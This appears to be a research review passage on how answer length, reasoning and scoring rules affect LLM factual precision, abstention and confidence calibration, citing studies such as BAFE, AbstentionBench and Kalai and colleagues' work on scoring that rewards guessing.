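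The automatic version of FActScore compares each claim with the subject's Wikipedia page and can reject true claims that the page omits. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty might mention that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which is on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) runs five Google searches per claim. It also rewrites vague claims, replacing "the film" with the film's title. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation), which checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for claims that fail that check.

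| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

The agreement figures come from 786 claims that three people labeled with full internet access. This disadvantages FActScore, which was designed to measure support in one chosen source. The claims come from only 18 biographies, and BAFE's developers ran the comparison themselves. More searching doesn't always help. For example, SAFE rejected the true claim that *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations after its searches kept returning a line about "50 nominations."

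Even BAFE disagrees with people on about one claim in nine, and automatic checkers like it may be too strict. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims and compared their labels with those from VeriScore, another automatic method. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Many apparent errors were claims that people judged to be supported.

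### The GPT-4o length study

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, which was around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. In the biographies, factual precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell less, from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

Because the researchers set the length, the difficulty of the subjects can't explain the drop. More than half of the drop in the biographies came between 100 and 200 words. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and each longer biography keeps everything in the shorter one, the second 100 words would be about 89.9% accurate and the next 300 about 89.4%. On those assumptions, precision falls once the model has covered the basics and then barely changes.

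The checker, BAFE, could account for part of the drop. If longer biographies contain more obscure details, BAFE may fail to find evidence for more of the true claims. Zhao and colleagues report its agreement with people only for all 786 claims together, so their result doesn't show whether BAFE is equally accurate on short and long answers.

### Do early errors spread?

Min and colleagues found that precision was lower toward the end of a biography and suggested two reasons. Basic facts such as nationality, which are common in training data, tend to come first, and early errors may lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues later tested both ideas and a third, that a model becomes less accurate as the text before each new claim gets longer.

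To check whether one error leads to others, they marked each claim in GPT-4o's biographies as right or wrong and measured how strongly errors clustered. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighboring claims and close to zero between claims further apart. If 9.5% of claims are wrong, a correlation of 0.1 means the chance of an error is about 19% right after another error and 9% after a correct claim. But neighboring claims often come from the same sentence and may share a mistake, so one error needn't have caused the next.

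The researchers also put false information into the first sentence and let GPT-4o continue. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| Part of the biography | Precision, original opening | Precision, altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

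The false opening had almost no effect on the accuracy of what followed. But most claims in the altered sentences were still true, and a wrong birthday hardly limits what a model can write about an actor's films. Giving someone the wrong profession would be a harder test.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found larger effects when it tested 16 open models on 600 requests that each asked for five facts about a topic. Accuracy was 51.3% for the first fact requested and 30.1% for the fifth. The next answer was right 24% of the time after three wrong answers in a row and 57% of the time after four right answers.

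Those runs of right and wrong answers could arise without any error causing another. Half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed. Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on half of the topics and 20% on the other half, and each answer is independent of the others on its topic. The next answer would then be right 24% of the time after three wrong answers, because the topic is probably a hard one, and 60% of the time after four right answers. These percentages are close to both results, although the rates used to calculate them are invented.

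Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, replaced the first wrong fact in 111 answers from three models and let the models continue. Substituting the correct fact cut the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, but substituting a different wrong fact reduced it about as much. Later claims therefore depend on earlier ones, but the improvement did not come from making the earlier claim true. When asked separately for the fact they had got wrong, the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases.

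### Does the length of the preceding text matter?

In another test, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write about a person's early life or personal life, and then write 200 words about the person's career. They varied the length of the first part and scored only the second. When the first part covered early life, precision in the career section was 92.50% after about 100 words and 92.26% after about 400. When it covered personal life, precision was 92.49% after about 150 words and 92.79% after 450.

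Differences this small don't suggest that the preceding text matters at these lengths. They are also further evidence against errors building up across an answer, since a longer first part would normally contain more errors. They don't rule out an effect in documents of many thousands of words.

### Running out of well-known facts

The remaining explanation, which Zhao and colleagues call "facts exhaustion," is that a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and has to add less certain details to reach the requested length. To test it, they kept each answer at 400 words and varied the number of topics. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts. They combined the answers so that each topic contributed the same number of words in both conditions.

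| Topics | Precision, one topic per answer | Precision, two topics per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.5% | 85.4% |

The remaining pair of topics, personal life and career, showed a similar gain. Because the answers were equally long, the difference can't be due to total length. It could arise because the model runs out of reliable facts about one topic.

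*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) found that false details appeared earlier in image descriptions when the researchers cropped the picture to about a third of its area, and also when the prompt already described the picture and asked for other details. In both cases the model had fewer obvious things left to mention.

The evidence favors facts exhaustion but does not establish it as the main cause. Zhao and colleagues did not measure what GPT-4o knew about each person, and they acknowledge that they could study the effect only from outside the model. A more direct test would be to ask the model a separate question about each false claim in a long answer. If it also got most of those questions wrong, missing knowledge would be the likely cause.

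One of their own examples would probably fail that test. In a 100-word answer, GPT-4o wrote that the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru became chief justice of a high court in February 2010. In a 200-word answer, it gave the year as 2009, which the researchers mark as an error. The model had produced a different date in the shorter answer, so it had not run out of facts. Ul Islam and colleagues found the same kind of inconsistency more widely. Nearly all their models were more accurate when they answered the five questions separately than together.

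*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) also suggests that models don't always use the reliable facts they have. An intervention at 16 to 48 tokens per response reduced the share of unsupported claims by 35% to 74%, while the responses stayed the same length and contained nearly as many claims. A model with no more reliable facts to use could hardly have improved that much.

### Evidence from newer models

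Zhao and colleagues ran their main experiment, which varied the requested length, only on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They repeated the test for clustered errors on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B, with similar results. The closest tests with newer models measure something different. For example, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) varied the requested length of answers based on supplied documents.

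*Lost in Stories* (2026) found that the number of contradictions in fiction written by models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp increased roughly in proportion to length. A constant error rate per word would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that the later text was worse. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in false claims toward the end of answers, but it had too few long answers for reliable statistics.

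OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares models on typical ChatGPT requests, with web browsing available. GPT-5's reasoning version made 7.2 correct claims per response, and 4.5% of its claims were incorrect. For o3, the figures were 7.7 and 12.7%. A newer model can therefore get a much smaller share of its claims wrong while giving almost as many correct ones. The comparison doesn't show what happens when either model has to write more. Also, people agreed with OpenAI's automatic grader on only 75% of the claims they checked.

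### More errors and more correct claims

Suppose that a 100-word biography contains 12 claims and a 500-word biography contains 60, with the precision that Zhao and colleagues measured. If each claim is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance that a biography contains no errors is its precision raised to the power of the number of claims, or 0.945¹² for the short one.

| | 100 words | 500 words |
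|---|---|---|
| Claims | 12 | 60 |
| Factual precision | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Expected correct claims | 11.3 | 54.3 |
| Expected wrong claims | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| Chance of no errors | 51% | 0.3% |

The longer biography adds about 43 correct claims and 5 wrong ones. A reader looking for leads to check might welcome the additions, but someone planning to copy the text into a reference work would have to find nearly six errors among 60 claims.

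Most of this change would occur even if precision didn't fall. At 94.5% precision, 60 claims would contain 3.3 errors on average, and the chance of no errors would be 3%. Just over half of the additional errors come from the greater number of claims, and the rest from the lower precision.

The independence assumption makes the longer answer look less accurate than it probably is, because errors concentrate in biographies of obscure people. In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer. If precision were 99% for half of the people and 82% for the other half, the average would still be 90.5%, but about 27% of the 60-claim biographies would contain no errors.

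The number of claims also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) split GPT-4o biographies averaging 96 words into about 24 claims each, twice as many as in the example. With 24 claims, the short biography would have 1.3 expected errors and a 26% chance of having none.

When a new model writes longer answers, they can contain errors nearly as often even if each claim is more reliable. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5, which thezvi quotes in *GPT 5.5*, the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4. According to the newsletter writer karozieminski, the chance that a response contained any error fell by only 3%, because GPT-5.5 put more facts into each answer. The tests used conversations in which users had reported a false statement, so they don't represent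 ordinary use.

### Combining precision with coverage

If factual precision is the only measure, a model can score higher by saying very little. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with FAITH, a method designed to make models more factual, and the model began to answer requests for biographies in a single sentence or less. Its precision was 37.4%, the highest of the six versions they compared and slightly above the 35.1% it had before training. But its average number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 0.4.

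F1 at K adds a measure of coverage. If an answer makes T claims, of which S are supported, and a complete answer needs K supported claims, then:

Precision: P = S/T

Recall: R = min(S/K, 1)

F1 at K = 2PR/(P + R)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a low value of either lowers it. The next table shows the score for each of the two invented biographies.

| K | 100 words | 500 words |
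|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 95% |
| 20 | 71% | 95% |
| 60 | 32% | 91% |

The short biography scores higher only if K, the number of claims a complete answer needs, is 11 or less, so the choice of K largely determines the result. The scores of real models are just as sensitive to K. Bang and colleagues cite results in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178.

No value of K is right for every reader. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets it to the median number of claims that the tested models produce, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the other models could shift the score for identical answers by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) argues that the median doesn't represent how many facts a complete answer needs, and reports precision and the number of supported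 claims separately.

F1 at K also gives an answer credit for true claims that have little to do with the request. When Amatya and colleagues removed claims that a language model judged irrelevant, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on more general requests. These drops are upper limits, since people agreed with only 55% of the removals they checked.

In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) collect facts from outside sources and count how many an answer includes, which avoids the need for a fixed K. On one set of general requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 38. Gemini covered 44.4% of the collected facts and GPT-4o mini 42.6%, but Gemini's precision was 28.6%, compared with 38.6% for GPT-4o mini. The additional claims seem to have added little coverage, though the two models differ in more than length.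 Precision is so low in this study because a claim counts as supported only if the retrieved sources confirm it, and most of the unsupported claims were unconfirmed rather than contradicted.

### Open descriptions and false premises

The higher precision of shorter biographies doesn't contradict Phare's finding that brevity does harm, because the two studies score different things. In an open description, every claim counts equally and the model can leave out doubtful ones. For a false-premise question, Phare's judges give a single verdict based on whether the answer rejects the premise.

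A model might answer Phare's question about elite units for French institutions by naming Italy and adding nine true statements about French politics. That reply would have a factual precision of 90% but fail the test. The reply "None" makes one correct claim and passes, although its F1 at K would be very low for any large K. An instruction to be brief could therefore raise a model's precision on biographies and still make it more likely to accept a false story.

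The two studies also tested different degrees of brevity. The shortest biographies ran to about 100 words, ample space to correct a false premise, while Phare's prompts asked for an answer "in a few words." Testing the same word limits on real and invented subjects could show whether there is a length at which models are precise and also reject false premises.

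## Deciding when not to answer

A language model that is unsure of a fact can guess, decline to answer, or give a vaguer answer that is more likely to be true. Witnesses in court face the same choice, and the psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith developed a theory of how people make it. They separate what a person remembers from what the person is willing to report, and a length limit could affect either one.

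### The report criterion

*Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Eyewitness Memory Reports in Autism* summarizes a model in which a person retrieves a candidate answer, judges how likely it is to be right, and volunteers it only if that confidence meets a criterion. Unlike the decision boundary in the diffusion model, this criterion applies after the person has stopped gathering evidence.

Koriat and Goldsmith also distinguish memory quantity from memory accuracy. *Retrieval, Monitoring, and Control Processes* traces this distinction to two ways of thinking about memory. Quantity, the number of items a person can recover, matters if memory is seen as a storehouse, while accuracy matters if memory is seen as a description of past events, which can be true or false. On a test with short answers, memory quantity corresponds to what AI researchers call accuracy (right ÷ all), and memory accuracy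 corresponds to correct given attempted (right ÷ attempted).

In Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments, people who could skip questions gave a smaller share of wrong answers than people who had to answer every one. When errors carried larger penalties, people who could skip were even more accurate, but they gave fewer right answers. An invented example shows how this happens. A person has a candidate answer to each of 100 questions and is 95% sure of 40 answers, 60% sure of another 30 and 20% sure of the remaining 30. On average, these confidence levels match how often the answers are right.

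| Criterion | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Correct given attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62% |
| 50% | 56 | 14 | 30 | 80% |
| 75% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 95% |

Raising the confidence criterion to 50% avoids 24 errors and loses 6 right answers. Raising it again to 75% avoids only 12 more errors and loses 18 more right answers. The tradeoff also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, someone who was 62% sure of every answer could only answer every question or none.

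### Coarser answers under a word limit

People who aren't sure enough of a detail can also give a less precise answer. In work by Goldsmith and others, a witness who isn't confident that a hat was navy blue may say that it was dark. Someone who is 40% sure that a battle took place in 1854 may be 90% sure that it took place in the 1850s. If they give only answers they are at least 75% sure of, they would give the decade but not the year.

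A word limit affects these options differently, as five possible replies to "When was the Battle of Balaclava?" show.

| Reply | Words |
|---|---|
| "1854." | 1 |
| "The 1850s." | 2 |
| "Possibly 1854." | 2 |
| "I don't know." | 3 |
| "Probably 1854, but I may be confusing it with another battle of the Crimean War." | 15 |

A limit of three words rules out only the last reply, and even a one-word limit allows "Unknown." Lack of space therefore doesn't force a model to guess. But such short replies leave out the reason for the doubt, which would help the reader decide what to check. If a hard token cap cuts off "1854, although I may be confusing it with another battle" after the first word, the reader sees an unqualified date.

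The requested format can matter more than the number of words. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, so "autumn" would have been a true one-word answer, but it wouldn't have fitted the format. The prompt asked for brevity and allowed the model to decline. Without another prompt for comparison, the example can't show whether the format contributed to the guesses.

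### When a guess pays

Whether a coarse answer or an abstention is worth giving depends on how the evaluator scores it. In the final version of that paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and scoring answers to match it. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

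p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right is then worth 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2 points on average, while one that is 70% likely to be right is worth 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2. At 75%, answering and abstaining are worth the same. (The 2025 version lists the penalty at this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

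The next table applies three penalties to the invented person with 100 candidate answers.

| Criterion | Score with no penalty (t = 0) | Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Score with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 24 | −52 |
| 50% | 56 | 42 | 14 |
| 75% | 38 | 36 | 32 |

The best criterion in each column matches t. An accuracy-only test has no penalty for wrong answers, so the best policy is to answer every question, including the 30 where the person is only 20% sure.

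The formula does not include length. Under accuracy-only scoring, a guess has an expected score of p and "I don't know" scores zero, however long the model's reasoning or visible answer is. More reasoning may raise p, but it can't make abstaining the better choice. This scoring also discourages coarse answers if the evaluator gives them no credit. Suppose "1854" is 40% likely to be right and "the 1850s" is 90% likely. With no penalty for errors, "1854" has an expected score of 0.4, while the decade earns nothing. If a correct decade earned half a point, its expected score would be 0.45, and it would be the slightly better answer.

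Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gave a little. They argue that developers who use such scores to choose models and training methods end up with models that guess. This scoring rewards guessing, but the researchers didn't train models under different scoring rules, so the size of its effect on how often models guess remains unknown.

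They measured how much models change their behavior when a prompt states the scoring rule. On SimpleQA questions with no stated rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and withheld an answer to 63.2%. When the prompt said that only right answers earned credit, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong and withheld 1.5%. Its accuracy rose 5.8 percentage points and its error rate rose 55.9, so it had been right to withhold most of the answers it withheld before. Its accuracy also passed the 20.6% of o4-mini, which had scored higher without the rule because it nearly always guessed.

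The researchers then tested a simple way to reduce errors in four larger models. Each model answered twice and checked whether its answers agreed. If they didn't, the software replaced the answer with "I don't know". The net score in the table is equivalent to a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score | Net score with check | Net score with penalty stated, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
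| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 | 14 |

For GPT-5, the figures imply that the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones from every 100 questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating the penalty in the prompt raised the net score about as much as the check did, without extra calls to the model.

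The models still answered too often when the penalty for errors was high. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so always saying "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right. The researchers acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that follows a stated penalty well may still guess in ordinary use.

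### Selective answering as reasoning grows

Researchers can keep the report criterion fixed while lengthening a model's reasoning, which lets them study the two separately. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme did this in *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025), testing two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 30 competition mathematics problems. They forced reasoning traces to lengths between 500 and 8,000 tokens. Software then withheld any answer to which the model assigned a probability below the chosen threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

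With the threshold at 0, the models answered every problem, and accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning. With a high threshold, the models answered few problems after short reasoning, but most of those answers were right. They answered more problems after longer reasoning, but the share of right answers sometimes fell.

As with a higher token cap, longer reasoning can lower the share of given answers that are right without making any answer worse. If a model gives 5 right answers and no wrong ones after a short trace, and 12 right and 3 wrong after a long one, that share falls from 100% to 80%, but the model's net score (right answers minus wrong ones) rises from 5 to 9. Jurayj and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1-32B's average confidence in its right answers increased with longer reasoning, even as it solved more problems.

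They scored the results with penalties of 0, 1 and 20 for a wrong answer, which correspond to values of t of 0, 0.5 and about 0.95. With a penalty of 1, both models scored much higher when they withheld answers below 0.95 confidence than when they answered everything. The two models performed about equally well when they had to answer every problem, but DeepSeek-R1-32B did much better than the other model at large reasoning budgets when both could withhold answers.

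The study covers only 30 problems, all solvable, and the software made every decision to abstain. In the 14-model study by Zhao and colleagues, each model decided for itself, and longer reasoning made some models decline less often and others more often. Longer reasoning can therefore give a model better grounds for deciding whether to answer, but it doesn't ensure that the model uses them.

### Questions without an answer

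A model should decline to answer some questions, however much it knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, including some that nobody can answer, some with false premises, and some that leave out necessary information. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers took ordinary problems and deleted everything before the final question.

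Their main measure is the share of such questions to which a model gives no definite answer. They count requests for clarification and answers with suitable caveats as abstentions. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention fell by an average of 24%. It fell even on mathematics problems, which reasoning models train on most. When a problem lacked information, the models often invented it and then solved the altered problem. Model size made almost no difference, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstaining about equally well.

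The researchers also cut off the reasoning of one model, s1.1, at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens. A higher limit raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones did not improve on one dataset and got worse on another. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model showed the same trend, while changing the effort level of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The reasoning traces expressed more doubt than the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but that their answers often don't reflect the distinction. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, these models seem to assess their answers reasonably well but set the criterion for giving them too low. However, some of the doubt in a trace may only reflect training, which teaches s1.1 to write "Wait"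 and criticize its own work. When the judge also read the traces, it more often found abstentions where the model should have answered.

A prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. Models therefore answer when they should abstain at least partly because they haven't been told that declining is acceptable.

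These results are compatible with those of Jurayj and colleagues. More reasoning can turn a weak candidate answer into a well-supported one when the problem is solvable. If the problem is missing a number, the best possible outcome is for the model to identify the gap, and a longer trace also gives it more opportunity to make up the number. The reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* date from early 2025 or before, so the 24% figure may not apply to current ones.

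### Questions with a missing referent

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026) made a closer comparison using newer open models. Five models answered 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one without the person or thing the question was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The correct answer was the same for both forms. The table gives the combined results.

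| Outcome | Complete question | Missing referent |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Error rate among attempts | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The models asked what the question meant about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their guesses were less reliable than their answers to the complete questions, but the hallucination ratio fell slightly because they attempted fewer questions. The two measures would lead to opposite conclusions about whether missing information makes models less reliable. Some of the shortened questions still contained strong clues, which helps explain how the models got nearly a third of them right.

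Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions stated what the model had assumed or mentioned the missing context. Such a warning can take as few as five words, as in "Apache, if you mean Geronimo", and it lets the reader see whether the model has understood the question.

The study also shows that graders can easily miscount abstentions. Two graders agreed closely, but both had marked many clarification requests as wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues found the problem before their final analysis and regraded 247 responses. Without that correction, the count of wrong answers to the incomplete questions would have been nearly twice as high.

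The researchers told the models in every prompt to answer "accurately and concisely," and turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest available level. The study therefore describes how models behave under these two conditions, but it can't show whether either one made the models less likely to ask for clarification.

### Current models

The strongest models also differ greatly in how often they guess. The AA-Omniscience benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October figures of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

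Although these rates aren't shares of all questions, they show that Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the lowest rate, gives fewer wrong answers overall than GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the highest, whatever their exact accuracy. Only Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% accuracy, answers more questions correctly than Astra, so Astra must miss at least about 21% of the questions. It gives wrong answers to 59% of those it misses, or at least 12% of all questions. Carbon's share would be at most 11% even if it got no questions right, and must be far lower, since it led the benchmark in October.

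The gap is not evidence about how reasoning effort affects answers, because the models come from different companies and were trained differently. Comparing one model at different effort levels would isolate the effect, but the published results for Claude Fable 5.2 cover only its top three levels, and its share of wrong answers barely changed across them.

### Varying length and permission together

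Jurayj and colleagues varied both reasoning length and the option to abstain, and Zhao and colleagues tested some models at several reasoning levels with and without an instruction to answer only when sure. Neither study limited the length of the visible answer. In its Phare test, Giskard asked models for shorter visible answers but didn't vary whether the prompt allowed them to decline. Kalai and colleagues varied the stated penalty but left length at its default.

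A test on Phare's factual questions could vary both the answer length and whether the prompt includes a penalty for errors or leaves out any mention of abstaining. In a hypothetical result, a one-word limit raises the hallucination ratio from 40% to 50% when the prompt doesn't mention abstaining, but only from 25% to 26% when it includes a penalty of 3. A developer could then keep answers short and avoid most of the increase in hallucinations by adding a sentence to the prompt. A third prompt could offer half credit for a true but less precise answer, to test whether models under a word limit would answer "the 1850s" instead of guessing the year.

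## Length and the calibration of confidence

A rule such as "answer only if you are at least 75% sure" is useful only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. A length limit could disturb that match. With less reasoning, a model might judge its own answer less accurately, and a shorter visible answer might leave out the model's doubt.

### Scoring confidence

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator groups answers by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values indicate better performance on both measures.

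A third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on how answers rank by confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The table applies all three to invented models that each get 65 of 100 questions right.

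| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 50 answers (40 right), 60% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0.10 | 0.215 | 0.66 |
| B | 65% on every answer | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| C | 95% on every right answer, 85% on every wrong one | 0.33 | 0.254 | 1.00 |

Model A is 10 percentage points too confident in both groups, so its ECE is 0.10. Model B has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help a reader choose which answers to check. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) prefer AUROC for this reason in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*. Model C is badly overconfident, but a developer who noticed the pattern could use it to catch every error.

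### Reading a model's confidence

An evaluator can estimate a model's confidence by asking the model for it, counting how often repeated answers agree, or looking up the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. These methods can give different results.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities. Four models without reasoning answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Later they saw their answers again and chose whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know." Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.53 to 0.65 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would give its answer to the user. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped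 with token probabilities, the rest still predicted that choice but no longer predicted correctness.

Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect how likely a model is to attempt an answer. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern, but their token probabilities were no longer clearly a better guide to correctness than their stated confidence, perhaps because these models resolve much of the uncertainty in the reasoning trace before the answer begins.

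### Human confidence and later evidence

The diffusion model of human decisions has trouble explaining confidence. In the model, a person answers when the accumulated evidence reaches a fixed boundary, so the total evidence is the same at every decision. With a drift rate of 0.5, noise of 1 and a boundary of 1, they should be 73% sure every time. People's actual confidence varies, and in many experiments it is lower after slow decisions.

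In 2010, Pleskac and Busemeyer proposed that evidence keeps arriving after the choice. If it arrives for a further time τ, the total moves on average by vτ, away from zero if the choice was right and back toward zero if it was wrong. Comparing a right choice with a wrong one gives:

AUROC = Φ(v√(2τ)/s)

In the same example, AUROC is 0.5 at the moment of choice, 0.69 after half a unit of time and 0.84 after two units. Accuracy stays at 73% because the person has already chosen. To explain why slow decisions come with less confidence, Pleskac and Busemeyer also let the drift rate vary between trials. Strong evidence then produces a quick choice and keeps building afterwards.

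Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues, in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, point out that this predicts a weaker link between time and confidence than people show. It also struggles when people choose and rate their confidence at the same moment. Their own results favor a Bayesian account, in which confidence depends on the evidence and on how long it took to collect. In a simple version, the person doesn't know the drift rate beforehand and expects it to vary normally around zero with standard deviation η, its sign showing which option is right. After time t, with a total of x in favor of the chosen option:

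Confidence = Φ(xη/(s√(s² + η²t)))

If η and s are both 1, an evidence total of 1 justifies 76% confidence after one unit of time, 69% after three and 63% after eight, because a total that takes longer to build up suggests weaker evidence. People in the study also seemed to lower their confidence when more time had passed, though not by exactly the right amount for the task.

### When further processing should help

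If the drift rate in Pleskac and Busemeyer's model is zero, AUROC stays at 0.5 however long the person continues. The point holds beyond that model. Let E be the evidence a decider has already used, and T some further text that depends only on E and chance. Then:

P(right | E, T) = P(right | E)

The extra text can't improve the best possible estimate of whether the answer is right, and it can do harm if whoever judges the answer mistakes it for new evidence. Someone who is 73% sure has odds of about 2.7 to 1. Counting the same evidence twice squares those odds to about 7.3 to 1, which raises confidence to 88% while accuracy stays at 73%.

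This limits the best possible estimate, and real models may fall far short of it. A model that gives 95% confidence for every answer could improve by comparing its answer with alternatives. On a closed-book question, a related fact that the model recalls halfway through its trace also counts as new evidence, even though it was already in the weights. Calibration should therefore improve while the model recalls facts or tests alternatives, then level off or get worse once the trace becomes repetitive.

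### Reasoning and stated confidence

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, nearly all with about 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two of these, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, mainly test factual recall, and the other four have multiple-choice questions on mathematics and other subjects. For each answer, the model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain."

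The reasoning models had better Brier scores and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, the published results for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimals on all six datasets, so one model's figures were probably copied by mistake. Without Qwen3, the count is 27 of 30. In a separate run, where the models stated confidence only in words, Qwen3's figures differ from QwQ's. Turning on Qwen3's reasoning in that run cut ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778.

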